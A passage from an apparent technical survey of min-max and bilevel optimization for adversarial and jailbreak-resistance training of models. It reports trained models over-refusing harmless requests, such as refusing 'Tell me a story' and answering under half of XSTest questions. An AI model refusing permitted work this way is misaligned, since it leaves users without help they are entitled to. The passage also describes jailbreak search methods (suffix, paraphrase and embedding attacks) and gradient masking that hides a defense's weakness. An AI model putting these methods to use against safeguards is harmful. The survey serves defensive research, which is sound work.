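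The first-order estimate can also have the wrong sign. With αa = 1.5 and K = 1, c is −0.5. The attacker's step overshoots zero but still halves the distance to it, so the attack works. The true gradient is −0.25aθ, but the first-order estimate is +0.5aθ. A developer who follows the estimate moves θ toward zero, where the attacker wants it. In a network, the steepest directions are most at risk because αa is largest there.

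In meta-learning experiments, the first-order method sometimes nearly matches full MAML and sometimes falls far behind. Chayti and Jaggi list published results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, where the first-order method reached 98.3% accuracy and full MAML 98.7% with one example per class. In their own experiments on MNIST-1D, a small benchmark of one-dimensional signals, the first-order method stayed below 55%, while full MAML reached about 95%. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%. Good accuracy on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the approximation will work well on another.

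*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) analyzes MAML with one inner step. Full MAML can bring the outer gradient as close to zero as desired, but the first-order version can stall while the gradient is still of order ασ, where α is the inner step size and σ measures how much the tasks differ. Extra computation does not remove this error, but it is negligible when the inner steps are small and the tasks are similar.

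That reassurance applies to meta-learning, where the leader and the follower minimize the same loss. A defender wants the fine-tuned model to do badly, so the outer gradient pushes away from the attacker's optimum, and neither Fallah's theorem nor the Omniglot result covers this case. Tamirisa and colleagues still use the first-order form for their simulated attacks, because differentiating through an attack may not be feasible.

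### Implicit differentiation

Unrolling depends on the path of the inner run. *Implicit differentiation* uses only its end point, on the assumption that this is an optimum. At an optimum the inner gradient ∇_y g is zero. When x changes, y* has to move so that the gradient stays zero, which determines the Jacobian:

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\big(\nabla^2_{yy} g\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} g.$$

For plain fine-tuning this is useless, since the starting weights do not appear in the attacker's loss and the formula gives zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore added a leash, a penalty (μ/2)‖w − θ‖² for straying from the starting weights. The Jacobian becomes

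$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\mu} H\Big)^{-1},$$

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the optimum. In the one-weight example with a = μ = 1, the leashed attacker stops at θ/2. The true gradient is then −θ/4, while the first-order approximation would give −θ/2.

For a large network, an iterative solver called conjugate gradient computes the product of the inverse matrix and the one vector needed, without computing the inverse itself. Each iteration uses a Hessian–vector product. Memory use doesn't grow with the length of the inner run, and any method can carry out the run. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) lists several approximations that need less computation, such as stopping the solver after a few iterations or replacing a Jacobian with the identity. With the leash, replacing the whole inverse with the identity gives the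 first-order approximation again.

Implicit differentiation gives an inexact gradient when the inner optimization stops early or the linear system is solved only approximately. Shaban and colleagues compared it with truncated unrolling for an inner problem whose largest curvature is κ times its smallest. By their formulas, ignoring constants, 20 iterations at κ = 100 reduce the error to about 12% with conjugate gradient and 82% with truncation. But this comparison assumes that the inner optimum is known. They warn that if the inner solution is only approximate, the implicit gradient may not be a descent direction.

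A network's loss curves downward in some directions, and the penalty that keeps the simulated attacker near its starting point must have a weight μ large enough to outweigh that curvature. Chayti and Jaggi guarantee this by setting μ above the largest curvature of the inner loss. In the one-weight example, this means μ > a, and the simulated attacker then stops less than halfway to its goal. A real attacker faces no such penalty, so the condition that makes the mathematics valid also makes the simulated attacker weaker than a real one.

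### Penalty and value-function methods

A *penalty method* turns the nested problem into a single-level one by charging for bad replies. Let g*(x) be the lowest inner loss the follower can reach, called the value function. The developer minimizes, over both x and y,

$$F(x, y) + \lambda\big(g(x, y) - g^*(x)\big).$$

The bracket is zero when y is a best reply and positive otherwise, so a large λ forces y close to a best reply. Let y_λ be the y that minimizes the whole expression for a given x. The gradient in x is

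$$\nabla_x F(x, y_\lambda) + \lambda\big(\nabla_x g(x, y_\lambda) - \nabla_x g(x, y^*)\big),$$

which contains no second derivatives. The last term comes from Danskin's theorem, applied this time to the follower's own minimum. *A First-order Generative Bilevel Optimization Framework for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an extended version that allows several best replies. The price is a second inner problem, because the developer needs both y* and y_λ.

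For the leashed attacker with a = μ = 1, the penalty gradient works out as

$$-\frac{\lambda\,\theta}{2(2\lambda - 1)}.$$

At λ = 10 the estimate is −0.263θ, about 5% too large in magnitude, and at λ = 100 it is −0.2513θ, about 0.5% too large. Increasing λ reduces this bias but magnifies any error in the two replies, because the estimate is λ times the small difference between them. With θ = 1, if each reply is off by 0.001, the error in the estimate can reach 0.02 at λ = 10 and 0.2 at λ = 100, which is almost as large as the gradient.

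The general theory has the same tradeoff. λ has to grow like 1/ε to reduce the error to ε (*On the Complexity of First-Order Methods in Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, 2024). *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that the main difficulty with a large λ is that it can amplify the noise in gradients estimated from small batches of data. It also finds that a large λ does not make the penalized objective less smooth.

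Chayti and Jaggi's own method solves the leashed problem twice, once with a little of the outer loss added and once with the same amount subtracted. It then divides the difference between the solutions by the difference between the two weights on the outer loss. Adding the outer loss with weight 1/λ and comparing with the unmodified solution would give exactly the penalty estimate, but using both sides cancels much of the bias. When the outer loss has weight 0.1, the error in the one-weight example falls from 5% to about 0.25%. On MNIST-1D the method came close to full MAML while using 25 megabytes of memory instead of more than 40. However, those models are tiny, and the method still needs accurate inner solutions.

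### Assumptions that large networks break

A strongly convex inner loss has exactly one minimum, and gradient steps approach it quickly. A common weaker assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It allows many minima but requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its lowest value, so gradient descent cannot get stuck above that value. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) notes that most first-order bilevel methods still focus on strongly convex inner problems.

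Large networks violate these assumptions. Their losses are not convex. Their minima are not unique, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. Fine-tuning also rarely reaches a minimum, because people stop when the budget runs out or a test score is good enough. ReLUs have a kink at zero, so networks that use them also lack the smoothness that Danskin's theorem requires.

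Some methods require less of the inner problem than others. Implicit differentiation needs an optimum with an invertible Hessian, and penalty methods need the minimum value of the inner loss. Unrolling needs only a definite sequence of steps that software can differentiate, and the first-order approximation needs even less. Developers can therefore use unrolling or the first-order approximation on a large network without proving anything about its inner loss, but they then have no proof that the outer loss will fall.

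*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) restates the known problems with an inner loss that is convex but not strongly convex: the outer objective can jump, and finding a point with a small hypergradient can be intractable. The jump can occur, for example, when the inner loss is xy with y between −1 and 1, because the minimizing y flips from +1 to −1 as x goes from negative to positive. The paper studies uniform convexity, an intermediate condition that allows the curvature to vanish at the minimum, as it does for y⁴. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) instead adds regularization to convex inner problems so that their solutions change in a well-behaved way.

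Nonconvex inner problems are harder. *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (2025) notes that a value-function method would have to find the global minimum of a nonconvex loss for every x, which takes too much computation to be practical. The paper instead optimizes a smoothed substitute for the outer objective. *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023) proves convergence when both levels may be nonconvex, provided that the distance to an inner solution can be controlled near the solution. The number of gradients needed to reach a target error ε grows like 1/ε³ without noise and 1/ε⁷ with it, so halving ε takes 8 times as many gradients without noise and 128 times as many with it.

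Special structure can replace convexity. In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) study a policy that gets a bonus for randomness. The values of its states solve an equation with exactly one solution, which repeated substitution always finds. By differentiating that equation, they obtain the hypergradient from first derivatives, although the policy's objective is not convex. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions. A language model has too many possible texts to list and represents its policy with a network, so the original difficulty returns.

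### Cost and bias compared

In the table, K is the number of inner steps, and S is the number of those steps kept after truncation. Memory is the extra memory a method needs compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Extra memory | Computation per outer step | Bias | Use in safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danskin's theorem | Does not grow with K | An exact inner maximum and one outer gradient | None if the maximum is unique and f is smooth | The ideal case for adversarial training |
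| Simple alternation | Does not grow with K | K inner gradients and one outer gradient | Unfinished search; in bilevel problems, also the missing response of the follower | Adversarial training on images, prompts and activations |
| Full unrolling | K sets of weights, or about √K with recomputation | The inner run and a backward pass through all of it | None for an attacker who takes exactly K steps | Short simulated attacks on small models |
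| Truncated unrolling | S sets of weights | The inner run and a backward pass through S steps | Shrinks exponentially with S under strong convexity; the whole signal is lost if x is only the starting point | Poorly suited to simulated fine-tuning |
| First-order approximation | About one extra set of weights | K inner gradients and one outer gradient | Remains however long training runs; can reverse the sign | Simulated fine-tuning, as in Tamirisa and colleagues |
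| Implicit differentiation | Does not grow with K | The inner run and a Hessian–vector product per solver iteration | Unfinished inner run or solve | Bilevel reward learning |
| Penalty method | A second copy of the inner variables | Two inner runs and a few outer gradients | Of order 1/λ, plus inner errors multiplied by λ | Bilevel preference learning, as in Shen and colleagues |

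## Why alternating training cycles, diverges or settles on a false solution

Alternating training can fail to solve a min-max problem even when both sides have correct gradients, because each side's step changes the problem that the other side faces. The simplest example is the game

$$f(x, y) = xy,$$

where the developer picks x to make f small and the attacker picks y to make it large, with no limits on either. Its Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point, is at x = y = 0.

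### A game that spirals outward

Suppose both sides take a gradient step at the same moment with learning rate η, so that x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the solution is then

$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for every learning rate η. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but it grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The pair (x, y) circles the solution about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% farther out. With η = 0.01 and ten times as many steps, the distance still grows by 65%.

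If the attacker updates y using the developer's new x, the spiral becomes a closed loop. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy never changes, so at η = 0.1 the distance from the solution varies by about 5% and never settles. The average position over many loops does approach the solution.

Giving the two sides different learning rates a and b doesn't prevent divergence in this game. When distance is rescaled to account for the two rates, the growth factor becomes √(1 + ab), which is still above 1.

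The extragradient method helps because each side responds to where the other is heading. Each side takes a trial step, computes its gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from where it started. The distance is now multiplied by √(1 − η² + η⁴) at each step, so it shrinks whenever η is below 1. At η = 0.1 it shrinks about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, though each step requires twice as many gradient computations.

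The trial step and the real step can also have different sizes. If the trial step has size γ and the real step has size η, each update multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 − γη)² + η², so the method converges when η < 2γ/(1 + γ²). For η = 0.1, the trial step must exceed about 0.05, and lengthening it from 0.1 to 1 makes convergence about 20 times as fast. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) gives the corresponding rate for games with many variables, where the strongest interaction between the two sides limits both step sizes.

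*Optimistic* methods avoid the extra computation by using the previous gradient to predict the next one. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proved that, for suitable step sizes, the method converges exponentially fast in any game of the form xᵀBy, where B is a matrix. Extragradient and optimistic methods also have guarantees for smooth convex–concave games, but neural networks rarely satisfy that condition.

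Adversarial training on images avoids some of this trouble. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that the inner maximization is a separate problem for each image. The search usually starts afresh each time, so the developer is not training against an attacker that persists between rounds. In the game xy with y limited to between −1 and 1, a complete search always picks the endpoint that is worst for the developer, so the developer's x moves toward zero and then oscillates within one step of zero. Cycling is a greater risk when the attacker is a model that keeps its weights from one round to the next.

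### When there is no saddle point

Jin and colleagues use f = sin(x + y) to show that a smooth function may have no saddle point, even a local one. Both slopes are zero only at the sine's peaks and troughs. At a peak, the developer can lower f by moving in either direction, and at a trough, the attacker can raise it in the same way.

They propose looking for a *local minimax point* instead, which keeps the order of moves. At such a point (x*, y*), the attacker has no better choice nearby. If the developer then moves x slightly, the attacker can answer with a small move that brings the loss back to at least its old level. Formally, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

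$$f(x^*, y) \;\le\; f(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; \max_{\|y' - y^*\| \le h(\delta)} f(x, y'),$$

where the attacker's allowed response h(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ.

Their example is f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. If the attacker stays at y = 0, the developer can lower the loss by moving x in either direction, so the origin is not a saddle point. But the attacker's best reply to any x is y = 2.5x, which makes the loss 5.25x², and this is lowest at x = 0.

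Unequal learning rates matter here. If both sides update simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the origin grows by about 10% per step in the long run. If the developer's rate drops to 0.01 and the attacker's stays at 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 8% per step. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that when the attacker's learning rate is large enough relative to the developer's, the stable resting points of gradient descent–ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

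A problem may have no local minimax point either. In the toy game with loss (x − y)², x = 0 is the developer's best choice only because the attacker can pick either end. An attacker searching locally from y = 1 cannot jump to y = −1, so the developer can lower the loss by moving x toward 1.

### The hardness results of 2026

Theorists usually study a weaker target, a *first-order stationary point*, where neither side can improve by more than a small amount ε by following its gradient. In the toy game, these are the points with x = y, where the loss is 0 and the attacker's position is the worst possible. Finding a stationary point therefore does not necessarily solve the problem, and even finding one can be extremely hard.

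When minimizing a smooth loss, gradient descent finds a nearly stationary point in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε². In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove that no method is this fast for general min-max problems. When the loss is neither convex in x nor concave in y, the number of loss or gradient evaluations any algorithm needs is, in the worst case, exponential in the number of variables, even for moderate accuracy and with unlimited computation between evaluations.

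A 2021 hardness proof applied only when one side's choice restricted the other's. Adversarial training has no such restriction, since the threat set doesn't depend on the weights. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even without that restriction. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast algorithm, and it includes finding Nash equilibria. They connect the result to cycling, since descent–ascent has no measure of progress comparable to the loss in minimization, which falls with every good step.

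The problem remains hard even when the loss function is simple. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extends PPAD-hardness to losses whose only terms are products of two variables, single variables and constants. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker hardness result for problems with just one variable per side. In that setting, the number of evaluations a deterministic algorithm needs grows at least like 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error, so two more decimal places of accuracy can take ten times as many evaluations.

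All four results concern worst cases constructed for the proofs. They rule out a general guarantee for alternating training, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to train.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In practice, adversarial training on images more often fails because the inner search is too weak. The search that uses the least compute, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates one gradient and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss according to that gradient. This finds the exact worst alteration if the loss is linear within the threat set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

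Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM against changes of up to 8 per pixel. The plain version classified 85.18% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under a strong PGD attack. Starting each search from a random point raised accuracy under the same attack to 44.01%. Training with a seven-step search raised it to 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

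This failure is called *catastrophic overfitting* because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training. The network has overfitted to the attack it was trained on, so accuracy drops even on the training images, unlike in ordinary overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the weak search (FGSM) had been almost as good as the strong one (PGD), which had never found an average loss more than 5% higher. The cosine similarity between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss was no longer close to linear, so the gradient at one point could not reliably predict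 the loss across the rest of the threat set.

Random starting points are only a partial fix. In the same study, they worked up to a limit of 9 per pixel, but at 10 the accuracy under attack was 0%. They seem to help mainly by making the average alteration smaller, since FGSM with a slightly shorter step and no randomness did about as well (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th.

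In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the collapse at much finer intervals. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, so training had almost no gradient pulling the weights back.

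This suggests resetting the weights to their running average when robustness drops, which takes little compute. Pan's base method, which also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, close to the 50.49% of multi-step training with averaged weights. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too.

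Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger pattern. In this case the trigger is the attack's own alteration. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset of the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few pixels. The failure of the linear approximation is better established than any explanation of why the weights drift to where it fails.

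### How training disables its own search

A one-pixel example shows how the loss can be low at the point a search tries and high elsewhere. Suppose an attacker can brighten a pixel by any amount δ between 0 and 1, and the network's loss is

$$\ell(\delta) = 12\,\delta\,(1 - \delta).$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 0 and the slope is 12, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is 0 again. At δ = 0.5 the loss is 3, so the network gives the correct label a probability of only 5%. A search with steps of 0.25 finds this point.

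This is gradient masking, since a successful attack exists but the gradient leads the search past it. Let M(θ) be the true worst-case loss and δ̂ the alteration that the search finds. The loss used in training is

$$L(\theta, \hat\delta) = M(\theta) - \big[M(\theta) - L(\theta, \hat\delta)\big],$$

where the bracket is the part of the worst case that the search misses. Training can lower this loss by making M smaller, which is what the developer wants, or by making the bracket larger, which leaves the network vulnerable.

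In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) called this kind of false solution a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designer intended. Alternating training holds the attack fixed while it computes the outer gradient, so no single step is designed to weaken the search for adversarial examples. But once the weights drift to a region where that search fails, the training loss is low and does little to move them away.

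One study found that training an ImageNet network against a single-step attack had weakened the attack itself. Image alterations computed from the trained network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, while alterations computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. The trained network's gradients also produced weaker attacks on other models. Against one undefended network, they caused a 31.1% error rate, compared with 39.2% for gradients from an undefended version of the same design. The study's remedy was to add attacks computed on other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't influence the strength of those attacks.

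Gradient masking can also come from a defense's design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients: operations with no usable derivative, added randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat sets that the defenses' developers had chosen. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defenses without this problem.

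### Warning signs during training

A growing oscillation in the loss suggests that each side's updates keep undoing the other's progress, especially if a lower learning rate only slows the oscillation. The loss can also diverge in training against simulated fine-tuning. Catastrophic overfitting is harder to notice because the training loss and the accuracy on unaltered images both look normal.

The most direct check is to run a much stronger search occasionally and compare its results with the training search's. A widening gap means the training search is failing. Wong and colleagues did this on a small batch of training images and stopped when accuracy under the stronger attack fell, which left them with a network that had 38.86% accuracy under attack instead of 0%. Stopping early has a drawback, since that network classified only 71.14% of unaltered images correctly.

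The stronger search must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. During the collapse Pan studied, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network. A sudden improvement against a weak attack is therefore a warning sign. The directions found by the weak and strong searches began to diverge 200–300 batches before the collapse, but measuring once per pass through the data did not detect this.

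Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that uses them.
- Random guessing finds alterations that a gradient search missed.
- A larger threat set doesn't make attacks more successful, or an unlimited one still leaves some images correctly classified.

None of these signs should appear if the gradient search works properly, but their absence is only weak evidence that it does. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defenses with obfuscated gradients don't show these signs.

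Large differences between random seeds are another symptom, and they also occur in defenses against fine-tuning. In the CIFAR-10 results that Pan compares, standard multi-step training averages 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points between seeds. ELLE, a single-step method, averages 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two healthy runs at 47% and one collapsed run at 3% would give almost the same figures, so possibly no network scored near the mean. A developer who trains only once could get a healthy or a collapsed network, and would need a strong attack on separate test images to tell which. In one of Pan's own runs, the network still did well under the ten-step attack on validation images after its robustness on test images had collapsed.

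## Adversarial training on prompts

Most attackers can change only the text they send to a model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. To write the min-max problem for jailbreaks, let q be a harmful request, a⁺ a safe answer to it and a⁻ a harmful answer. The threat set S(q) contains other prompts that ask for the same thing. The developer solves

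$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{q' \in S(q)} \big(\log p_\theta(a^- \mid q') - \log p_\theta(a^+ \mid q')\big)\Big] + L_{\text{use}}(\theta),$$

where p_θ(a | q′) is the probability that the model gives to answer a after prompt q′. Lowering the bracket makes the harmful answer less likely (the "away" term) and the safe answer more likely (the "toward" term). L_use is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything.

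In practice, the search usually tries only to make the harmful answer likely and ignores the safe one, so the problem is strictly bilevel.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace one whole token with another, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement might help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, too many to try them all. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of resistance to harmful requests, reports that one strong search of this kind takes 20 minutes on a data-center processor for a model with 7 billion parameters.

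Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Deleting "process" from "How do I kill a Python process?" changes the request, while translating the question into Finnish changes every word but keeps the request the same. A developer therefore can't define S(q) as everything within some radius of q, and in practice it is the set of prompts that the chosen search can produce. Certificates that cover a fixed radius have no obvious equivalent for text.

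### People as the search

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had people search for adversarial prompts. Their system was meant to continue short pieces of fan fiction without ever describing an injury to a character. One model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier blocked it if it seemed to describe an injury. The researchers counted any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

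The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets. Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples designed to fool it, and a language model paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round with the ordinary classification loss.

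Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could try again, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Doubling the time an attack takes does not rule attacks out. The doubling may also overstate the gain, since a classifier could slow the contractors down by learning their writing style without getting better at recognizing injuries in general. On 2,447 injuries in ordinary test snippets, the original and final classifiers each missed two, too few to show whether training had helped. The researchers also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, using the same tool with different tactics.

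### Stored prompts

Human attackers and automated searches that start from scratch are too slow to respond to every training update. R2D2, the training method introduced with *HarmBench*, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each update, it takes eight of them, improves them slightly against the current model and trains on the result. It also periodically resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. A stored prompt is still a valid input after the weights change, so the search can resume where it stopped.

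The full training run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running a complete 20-minute search for eight prompts at each of the 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

R2D2 combines the toward term, the usefulness loss and an away term of the form −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Suffix attacks, which append optimized tokens to a request, succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request.

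*HarmBench* reported only a modest loss of usefulness, with a conversation score of 6.0 out of 10 against 6.5 for a comparable model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger loss. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Politely worded harmful requests could also get answers. Many standard knowledge tests miss this problem because they omit chat formatting, and the model refuses much less without it.

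### Continuous perturbations of embeddings

Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues search over embeddings instead of text. In their threat set, each token's embedding can move by up to ε, and they search with the same projected gradient descent that works on images.

The first method from Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT, uses the toward, away and usefulness terms, but its away term is log p instead of R2D2's −log(1 − p). The difference matters once the harmful answer is unlikely. Lowering its probability p from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces log p by 6.9 but reduces −log(1 − p) by only 0.001, so R2D2's term almost stops training the model. The log p term keeps training the model to lower p, so CAT needs a cutoff to keep the term from dominating. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term in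 their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no separate usefulness data. It minimizes

$$\Big(\log \frac{p_\theta(a^+ \mid q + \delta)}{p_0(a^+ \mid q)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(a^- \mid q + \delta)}{p_0(a^- \mid q)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where δ is the perturbation and p₀ gives the original model's probabilities. The loss asks the model to favor the safe answer by a fixed margin more than the original did, so there is no reward for going further. A smaller β means a larger margin, which made models more robust and less useful.

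By their count, R2D2's training took 166 million passes through the network, 299 times as many as CAPO's roughly 553,000. *MixAT* (2025) estimates a smaller difference in processor time, with 128 hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

Searching over embeddings takes less compute than searching over prompts, but it covers a different set of attacks. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type. The allowed perturbations are also only 5–10% of the average embedding norm, which is probably too small to turn one token into another, and they can't make the prompt longer. Even a perfect solution over embeddings would therefore give no guarantee against jailbreaks, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

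Some of those experiments are encouraging. Fine-tuning without the perturbations produced no robustness, so the robustness depended on the inner search. For one model trained with CAPO, no attack succeeded on any of 40 harmful requests, although a true success rate of about 7% could also produce that result. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models, all variants of the same one.

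Theory offers some further support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes why robustness to shifted embeddings can carry over to text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Fu and colleagues that training on text suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes quadratically longer. Neither result covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

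### Mixtures of text and embeddings

*MixAT* combines the two kinds of search. It first paraphrases the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. If R(q) is the set of paraphrases, the threat set is

$$S(q) = \{\, r + \delta : r \in R(q),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. The losses are the same as in CAT. The table compares the methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack in the test succeeded. The column on harmless requests gives the share of XSTest questions that the model answered. XSTest is a set of 250 questions that sound dangerous but are not.

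| Training | Suffix attack succeeds | Paraphrase attack succeeds | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Conversation score (of 100) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 | – |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 50.2 | $192 |
| CAT | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 53.7 | $20 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 | $9 |
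| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 | $11 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 | $80 |

R2D2 and the paraphrase-only method each did well against the kind of attack they trained on and badly against the other, and both had a 77.5% failure rate when the attacker could choose the attack. An average over attacks would not show this. MixAT did much better on the worst case, including against several rewriting attacks it had not trained on.

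The improvement came with a lot of over-refusal, especially on models that started out safer. MixAT reduced the "any attack" figure from 90% to 25% on Llama3-8B, but the model then answered only 40.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98.0%. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the share answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. Multiple-choice scores barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the over-refusal.

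Keeping the inner search up to date also matters. Generating all the attacks in advance on the untrained model raised the "any attack" figure on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%. Developers make the same mistake when they train on attacks already in circulation.

Two of these studies disagree about whether R2D2 or CAT is more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attack using a second language model to rewrite requests succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for a released CAT model, using the same attack and the same 40 requests. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Since an attack search can only underestimate the worst case, it is safer to use the higher figure for each method, which leaves little difference between them.

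### An attacker model trained alongside the defender

Another way to keep the attacks current is to train a language model to write them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles. In each round it rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers the result as the defender. A separate judge scores the exchange. With π_A for the attacker's policy, π_D for the defender's and r for the score, the basic problem is

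$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}[\, r(\text{prompt}, \text{answer}) \,].$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a plain refusal and negative values for unsafe answers. Here the defender maximizes because r is a reward, not a loss.

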